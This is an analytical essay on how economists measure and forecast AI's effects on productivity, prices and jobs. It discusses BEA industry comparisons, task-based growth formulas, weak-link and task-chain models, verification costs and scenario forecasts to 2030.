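BEA's economists have looked for an effect of AI in the national accounts. Highfill and Samuels used census surveys to rank 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. In 2022 these were information, real estate, professional services, head offices and private education. They then compared the 61 detailed private industries in these sectors before and after the start of 2022. A second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), applied the same method to prices.

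Their estimate is the change in the AI-intensive industries minus the change in the others. The table gives average growth in percent a year, and the last column gives the estimate in percentage points.

| | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output prices | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −2.3 |
| TFP | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
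| Labour productivity | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Labour's contribution to output growth | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Compared with other industries, the AI-intensive industries had slower price growth, faster total factor productivity growth and a smaller contribution from labour to growth. But much of each estimated difference comes from changes in the other industries. Labour productivity growth rose only from 2.9% to 3.0% in the AI-intensive industries, while it fell to zero in the others. Prices rose faster than before in both groups.

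Industries that use little AI include farming, mining, construction, transport and restaurants. In 2022 and 2023, many of them faced surging energy and food prices or were rehiring after the pandemic. The method depends on such shocks affecting high-AI and low-AI industries equally. If they hit the low-AI industries harder, the estimates include the difference as an effect of AI.

The TFP estimate is also hard to reconcile with how few firms used AI. A sector qualified as AI-intensive if at least about 7% of its firms reported using AI in 2022, and firms that had only tested it counted as users. If AI users produced 30% of the output in these sectors, AI would have had to raise TFP growth at those firms by 7 points a year to raise it by 2.1 points across the whole group. Most of those firms cannot have been using generative AI for long, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

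Highfill and Samuels also tried ranking sectors by AI use in 2018. That ranking replaces education with finance and insurance in the AI-intensive group and leaves the rest of the group the same. With this one change, the productivity estimates are no longer statistically significant, but the price estimate stays at about −2.4 points and the estimated labour saving remains.

The price result might seem to confirm the productivity result, but both come from the same data. BEA's accounts link them with an identity:

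Output price growth = contribution of input prices − TFP growth

If a producer lowers its prices while its input prices stay the same, the accounts record higher TFP. Differences in input prices nearly cancel out in the estimates, because labour costs contributed less to price growth in the AI-intensive industries and capital costs contributed more. Higher TFP growth therefore accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.3 points by which price growth was slower in those industries. Any error in an industry's price index causes an equal and opposite error in its TFP.

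Such errors are likely in professional services, where some price indexes follow hourly rates and miss any fall in the hours worked per matter. If AI cuts those hours by 10%, measured TFP growth is about 10 points too low, so the BEA estimates understate AI's effect.

Where an industry's price index is built from its costs, measured TFP growth is zero whatever AI does. If pay rises more slowly in such an industry, its measured price also rises more slowly, which would look like a benefit of AI even if AI had done nothing. If four of the 11 AI-intensive industries had such indexes, the other seven would need average TFP growth of 3.2% to produce the group's 2.0%. Head offices are a likely example of an industry with a cost-based index, since they mostly serve their own companies and sell little at a market price.

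When statisticians miss productivity gains in business services, those gains appear in the clients' industries instead. This would make the productivity gap between AI-intensive industries and the others look smaller than it is.

Highfill and Samuels say their results are preliminary and do not establish that AI caused the differences. They compare groups of industries, not firms with and without AI, and do not separate companies that produce AI from companies that use it. They also note that if AI is expensive, firms might be temporarily holding down pay to afford it, which would lower prices without any gain in efficiency.

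Slower price growth in some industries does not mean that AI is lowering inflation. The Federal Reserve's vice chair says that investment in data centres is currently adding to demand and inflation (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes lower inflation from AI as possible but not yet evident. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because publishers have added AI features. If so, some of the recorded price increase reflects better quality, and the figures understate software output.

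### Can mismeasurement explain missing gains?

Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceive larger productivity gains than have been measured. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although its effect is not clear in national data. One explanation is that the statistics miss the gains, though the same argument could excuse any disappointing result. Another is that executives overestimate the gains, as the developers in METR's trial did.

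Syverson tested an earlier version of this explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). US productivity growth had roughly halved after 2004, and some economists suspected that the national accounts were missing the value of smartphones, search engines and social media. Syverson calculated that the slowdown had reduced annual output by at least $2.7 trillion by 2015 and asked whether unmeasured digital output could be that large.

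He found four reasons to doubt it. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country produced or used. Published estimates of what consumers gained from the internet fell far short of $2.7 trillion. To account for the missing output, the digital industries' true output growth would have had to be several times the official figure. Finally, national income had exceeded national spending since 2004, which could have meant that companies were paying workers to make things they gave away. But that gap began to open before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

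The test does not carry over directly to AI, because productivity growth has risen since 2022 and there is no slowdown to explain. AI's supporters expected gains that might be missing from the figures, but these are much smaller than the shortfall of about 15% of GDP that Syverson studied. If AI had raised productivity growth by half a percentage point for two years without this appearing in the figures, the missing output would be 1% of GDP.

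Official figures could miss a gain of 1% of GDP only if they contained a large error in a small part of the economy. Suppose the professional services most affected by AI produce 20% of GDP but sell three-quarters of their output to other businesses. Missing gains in those sales do not affect GDP, so the error would have to be in the remaining sales to consumers and governments, which make up 5% of GDP. Statisticians would have to understate that output by about a fifth. Legal help for households and government services valued at cost could contribute to such an error, but a fifth would be a large error after two years of mostly light AI use.

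Free chatbots could fill the gap only if consumers valued them highly. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, or more than $1,000 a year for every adult. Heavy users may well get that much value from a free service, but many people rarely use one. GDP also isn't meant to measure this benefit.

Syverson's 2017 test was mainly about goods and services that the accounts might have missed, so it does not rule out the J-curve, which concerns unrecorded investment. He writes that even persistently slow productivity growth would not show that AI has no effect. The J-curve is therefore hard to refute with productivity figures alone, but surveys of working time could test it. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, firms would have to raise unrecorded investment by 3% of national output. If that investment were all staff time, and each hour were worth as much as any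 other hour of work, the average full-time worker would spend over an hour a week more than before on training and redesigning work.

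## From measures to forecasts of automation

National productivity figures describe the past, but governments and firms also want to know how much work AI will take over in the next five or ten years. Forecasters usually estimate this by multiplying a few of the measures described so far, so an error in any of them carries into the forecast.

### The task-based growth formula

The best-known forecasts start from Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. For example, if contract review makes up 0.2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.02%. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to all the tasks that AI might make cheaper. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula:

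TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × average saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs in exposed tasks

The last factor is included because AI saves labour but leaves the other costs of a task unchanged. Acemoglu forecast a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel forecast 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to both forecasts.

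| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Different estimates of exposure account for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings of individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that rates the abilities a job requires. That figure is a share of tasks, and they assumed the share of GDP would be similar. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows Acemoglu's framework but estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed.

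Both papers based their estimates of the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images. It found that, at the prices of the time, US firms would have gained by automating only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu used this figure for the whole decade, while Aghion and Bunel allowed for cheaper computing. If costs fall by 22% a year, the share reaches about 50% after ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, it reaches about 80%. Zhu estimates that token prices for a given capability fell by about 40% a year in 2025 and 2026, so a share of 50% may be too low. But the price of AI is only part of the cost if a person still has to check the result.

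To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, which found gains of 14% for customer support agents and 40% for writers. Aghion and Bunel raised the support figure to 25%, because those agents' gains grew over the first months, and added an experiment that found a 56% gain for programmers. These percentages don't all measure the same thing, since the writers took 40% less time, while the support agents solved 14% more problems per hour, or spent 12% less time on each. Correcting for this lowers Acemoglu's average only from 27% to 26%. The correction would matter much more with today's tools, because a worker who becomes three times as fast produces 200% more per hour but reduces the cost of each task by only 67%.

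Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with the lowest and highest values they found for each input, which gave 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

### The same formula with different instruments

A forecaster can take the share of tasks from an exposure score, such as Penn Wharton's 40%, or from a usage record. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 14%, the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people use Claude significantly. The estimate of time saved per task can come from an experiment, such as the 13% fewer hours per problem in customer support, or from Claude's own estimates of how long people would have needed without it. Those estimates imply that people work about five times as fast with Claude, which saves 80% of their time.

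The table shows the TFP gain over ten years for each combination, if half of the tasks are worth automating and labour's share is 57%.

| Source for the share of tasks | Saving from the experiment (13%) | Saving from Claude's estimates (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score (40%) | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Usage record (14%) | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The highest forecast is almost 18 times the lowest, and each input is biased in a direction that is easy to identify. The exposure score includes tasks for which nobody may ever use AI, while the usage record includes only what people already do with one company's product. The support agents used an assistant from 2020 and 2021 that was much weaker than current ones. Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking its work after the chat ends. The 9.1% forecast therefore uses two inputs that are probably too high, and the 0.5% forecast uses two that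 are probably too low for a ten-year forecast. In the other two cells, the errors partly cancel by chance.

The saving is negative in some trials. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer with AI. A firm that knew this would not have adopted it, so the formula would give a gain of zero. But the developers believed AI had made them faster. Firms with the same belief would adopt a tool that slowed them down, and the formula does not account for that mistake.

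Multiplying average AI use by the average saving causes another error. Suppose people use AI for 80% of the work in one half of the exposed tasks and save 50% there. In the other half, they use it for 20% of the work and save 10%. Average use is 50% and the average saving is 30%, which multiply to 15%, but the true saving is 21% of the cost of all exposed tasks. People tend to use AI most where it helps most, so a forecast from averages is likely to be too low unless the saving was measured only among people who chose to use AI.

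The formula also does not directly estimate how much labour AI replaces. Korinek and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, a given cost saving adds the same amount to TFP whether AI does the task alone or helps a person do it.

### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. When AI makes part of a job many times faster, the remaining parts become weak links:

Speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

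Here s is the share of working time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that work becomes. If s is 0.5 and k is 10, an hour's work becomes 30 minutes of unchanged work and 3 minutes of sped-up work, so the whole job is only 1.8 times faster. If k were 1,000, the job would still be slightly less than twice as fast. Raising s to 0.75 and leaving k at 10 makes it 3.1 times faster. A forecaster therefore learns more from evidence that AI can do new kinds of task than from evidence that it does the old ones faster.

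This version of the formula assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions, so that no amount of extra drafting can make up for a negotiation that nobody held. Korinek and colleagues use a more flexible assumption, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks:

Speed-up = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

With σ at zero, this is the same as the first formula. With σ at 0.5, the value they use, the job with s of 0.5 and k of 10 becomes 2.3 times faster, and it could become at most 4 times faster however large k gets. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up with k still at 10 approaches 3.2, and the upper limit rises without bound. Published estimates of σ for the whole economy lie on both sides of 1, so economists who agree on what AI can do may still disagree widely about growth.

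Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a weak-links model to US history. Machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. They calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private businesses would have had almost no TFP growth up to 2023. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the firm saves nothing at first and the benefit builds up as the machines improve. A forecast that applies the saving measured soon after adoption to a whole decade may therefore be too low.

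Even so, Jones and Tonetti's growth forecast is cautious. Growth speeds up for at least the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. They call these numbers very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they describe this estimate as the weak link in their results.

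### Linked tasks and sudden jumps

Weak links slow AI's effect but do not cause sudden jumps in it. Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains can produce a jump, because workers in the model perform tasks in a fixed order and may let AI do several in a row before checking the results.

Suppose a job has five steps that take an hour each by hand. A check takes 20 minutes, whether it covers one step or all five, and always finds any error. If it finds one, the worker redoes by hand everything the check covered. The table compares checking after every step with checking once at the end.

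| AI's success rate per step | Minutes with five checks | Minutes with one check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 220 | 297 |
| 80% | 160 | 222 |
| 90% | 130 | 143 |
| 95% | 115 | 88 |
| 99% | 103 | 35 |

As AI's success rate on each step rises from 60% to 90%, the worker keeps making five checks, and the job gets 30 minutes shorter for every ten percentage points. At about 92%, making one check becomes the better choice, so the worker drops the other four at once. The rise from 92% to 99% then saves almost as much time as the rise from 60% to 90% did. A benchmark of single steps would show steady progress throughout, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the early time savings would greatly underestimate the later ones. If the firm can also use shorter chains, the number of checks falls in several smaller jumps, starting at about 79%, when checking steps in pairs becomes the better choice.

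The jump depends on two conditions. The steps that suit AI must be next to each other, because a step that only a person can do breaks the chain. Checking a long chain must also take less time than checking each step separately. If checking five steps together took 100 minutes instead of 20, the chain would never be worthwhile in this example, however reliable AI became. The second condition is plausible for a chart that a data scientist can compare with known totals, but less so for a long contract in which someone must read every clause.

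Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with records of Claude use to test whether the order of steps in a workflow affects which ones AI does. AI did consecutive steps more often than chance would predict. It was more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also did the adjacent steps. When the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow, AI did fewer of them, even if they made up the same share of all steps. Exposure scores don't reflect this effect because they count tasks without regard to their order.

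These correlations come from one period, so they support the idea of chains but do not show that jumps occur. For many occupations, Demirer and colleagues also had to ask a language model for the order of the tasks, although its answers largely matched two sets of processes that people had documented or computers had logged. They also describe a 2026 model by Gans and Goldfarb in which jumps arise differently, as workers shift the time that AI saves to their remaining tasks.

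### Does AI take over measurable work first?

Checking is also central to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In their theory, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because verification takes human time. They predict that AI will take over any work that can be reduced to a metric, however prestigious, and that human verification will then limit the economy's useful output.

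The legal team from the earlier example pays $300 per contract for its AI tool and $1,200 for the lawyer's four hours. If the tool became free, the cost of a review would fall from $1,500 to $1,200, or by 20%. Halving the lawyer's time would cut the cost by 40%.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four groups by how costly it is to automate and to verify. AI can safely take over work that is cheap both to automate and to verify. People keep the work that is hard to automate, whether or not anyone can verify it. The authors worry about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because each firm can save money by delivering it unchecked while other people bear part of the damage.

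Some of the evidence fits the theory. Claude could translate Bun in 11 days largely because an existing test suite ran over a million checks on the result. At Anthropic, agents produced more than people had time to read. On GitHub, lines of code rose far more than releases, although a shortage of good product ideas could also explain the gap.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI automates measurable work first. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT replaced most of the participants' writing, even though expert graders often disagreed about a text's quality. Data entry is among the easiest office work to measure, but only about half as many keyers used AI as exposure scores predicted, at least among those who still had their jobs.

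Work that is hard to measure could instead go to AI early, because nobody notices the errors. Buyers of credence goods cannot judge what they receive, so a seller who replaces expert work with unchecked AI output may lose no customers. Buyers would object at once to errors that are easy to see, such as a program that crashes. Catalini and colleagues allow for early automation of hard-to-measure work in the group of tasks that worries them, so their theory does not clearly predict which work goes first. To test it, researchers would have to rate how easily a person can verify each task before looking at which tasks AI has taken over. Otherwise they might rate a task as easy to verify because AI already does it.

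AI might also speed up verification. Suppose the lawyer spends three of the four hours checking and one advising the client. If AI made the checking ten times faster, a review would take about 1.3 hours. Advising the client would become the bottleneck, and a forecast that treats human checking as a permanent limit would be too low.

Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. Suppose ten of 100 AI-drafted contracts contain a serious error, and an AI checker normally catches 80% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the drafter's, two bad contracts get through. But if neither system recognises five of the ten errors, the checker misses those five and one of the others, so six get through. A firm that expected two would overstate the quality of its output, and so would any statistic based on its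 figures.

Systems probably share blind spots to different degrees in different professions. Programmers can run tests that work completely differently from the model that wrote the code. Lawyers mostly have to rely on another reader. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that an AI reader would not be fully independent.

### Scenarios for 2030

The paper by Korinek and colleagues is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. It models AI's effect on the US economy up to the start of 2030 in three scenarios. For productivity it uses almost the same formula as Acemoglu:

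TFP gain ≈ labour's share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × gain per instance

An instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. The gain is the natural logarithm of the speedup, so 0.45 means working about 1.57 times as fast. In the "substantial" scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%.

| Input | Evidence for mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
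|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14%, from records of Claude use | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances done with AI | 10%, a judgement based on surveys of firms | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance | 0.30 to 0.45, from trials and leading firms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that automates | About half of Claude chats | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | About 0.5, from 1987 to 2017 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

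Korinek and colleagues use some measured inputs that are the same in every scenario. In a government survey, for example, 62.4% of workers are in what they call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. But every value in the last three columns is an assumption, and the scenarios differ because of those assumptions. They say that the scenarios are not predictions and give them no probabilities.

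| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate of cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also leads firms to invest in more capital. The figures for jobs depend on how much AI use replaces people instead of helping them, which is among the least reliable inputs. The share of labour's tasks that AI takes over, after subtracting new human tasks, is roughly:

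Net displacement = (1 − new tasks per automated task) × automation share × share of tasks AI affects × share of instances done with AI

The "substantial" scenario gives 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 6.8%. With the "modest" scenario's automation share and new tasks, the result would be 3%, but the TFP formula would still give 3.2%. The starting point for the automation share comes from the form of Claude conversations, which is a poor guide to whether AI replaced paid work.

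The current data cannot show which of the three scenarios is closest, because all three start from the same point and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The mid-2026 inputs imply that AI performs 1.4% of the economy's task instances (14% × 10%) and has raised TFP by 0.3% to 0.4%. The TFP gain would be 1.3% if the gain per instance were as large as Claude's own estimates suggest.

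In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI. When the median answers are used as inputs, the model's results are close to the "substantial" scenario. This is weak support for the scenario, because the survey did not cover every input and they took the rest from that same scenario. The answers also varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half.

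The model leaves out some effects that would raise the estimates and some that would lower them. It excludes rapid progress in robots and any improvement in AI from faster research beyond what the scenarios assume. It also excludes the fall in spending that could follow if many people lost their jobs, which would make unemployment worse.

### Extending trends

A simpler way to forecast is to extend a past trend. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that they succeeded half the time at tasks of that length, and that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach almost seven hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so this forecast was too low. It assumed a constant pace, but progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic.

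Frey and Osborne put the probability that computers would take over bookkeeping and similar work at 97% or more. That looks far too high if read as a forecast of job losses, since US employment in these services doubled between 1990 and 2024. But they had rated what computers could do, not how many bookkeepers customers would want once the service became cheaper. METR's trend was too low about capability, so a forecaster who extends a capability trend and assumes that jobs will fall in proportion could underestimate capability and overestimate job losses.

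Forecasts that extend past trends in national productivity can be too low or too high. Aghion and Bunel show that US labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007 and 1.0% from 2008 to 2017. Extending the first rate from 1995 would have underestimated output per hour in 2007 by about 10%, and extending the second from 2007 would have overestimated output per hour in 2017 by about 12%.

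Aghion and Bunel's second forecast is based on earlier technologies instead of the task formula. Annual productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8% to 3.1%, when electricity spread in the 1920s. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread. They expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 points for a decade from 2024.

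The timing of this forecast depends on which year counts as the start of AI. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace a central drive shaft with separate motors and rearrange their machines. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect the gains to arrive now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move the gains to the 2050s. Firms may also reorganise office work faster than they rebuilt factories, which would bring the gains sooner.

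US output per hour has grown about 0.7 points a year faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s, so the outcome so far looks close to the lower end of their range. But the acceleration began before AI could have caused it, so it does not confirm the forecast. Acemoglu's forecast is even harder to check, because an extra 0.07 points a year would add up to less than 0.2% in two years, and statisticians regularly revise the figures by more than that.

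More accurate forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle most of these disagreements. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The experts disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds.
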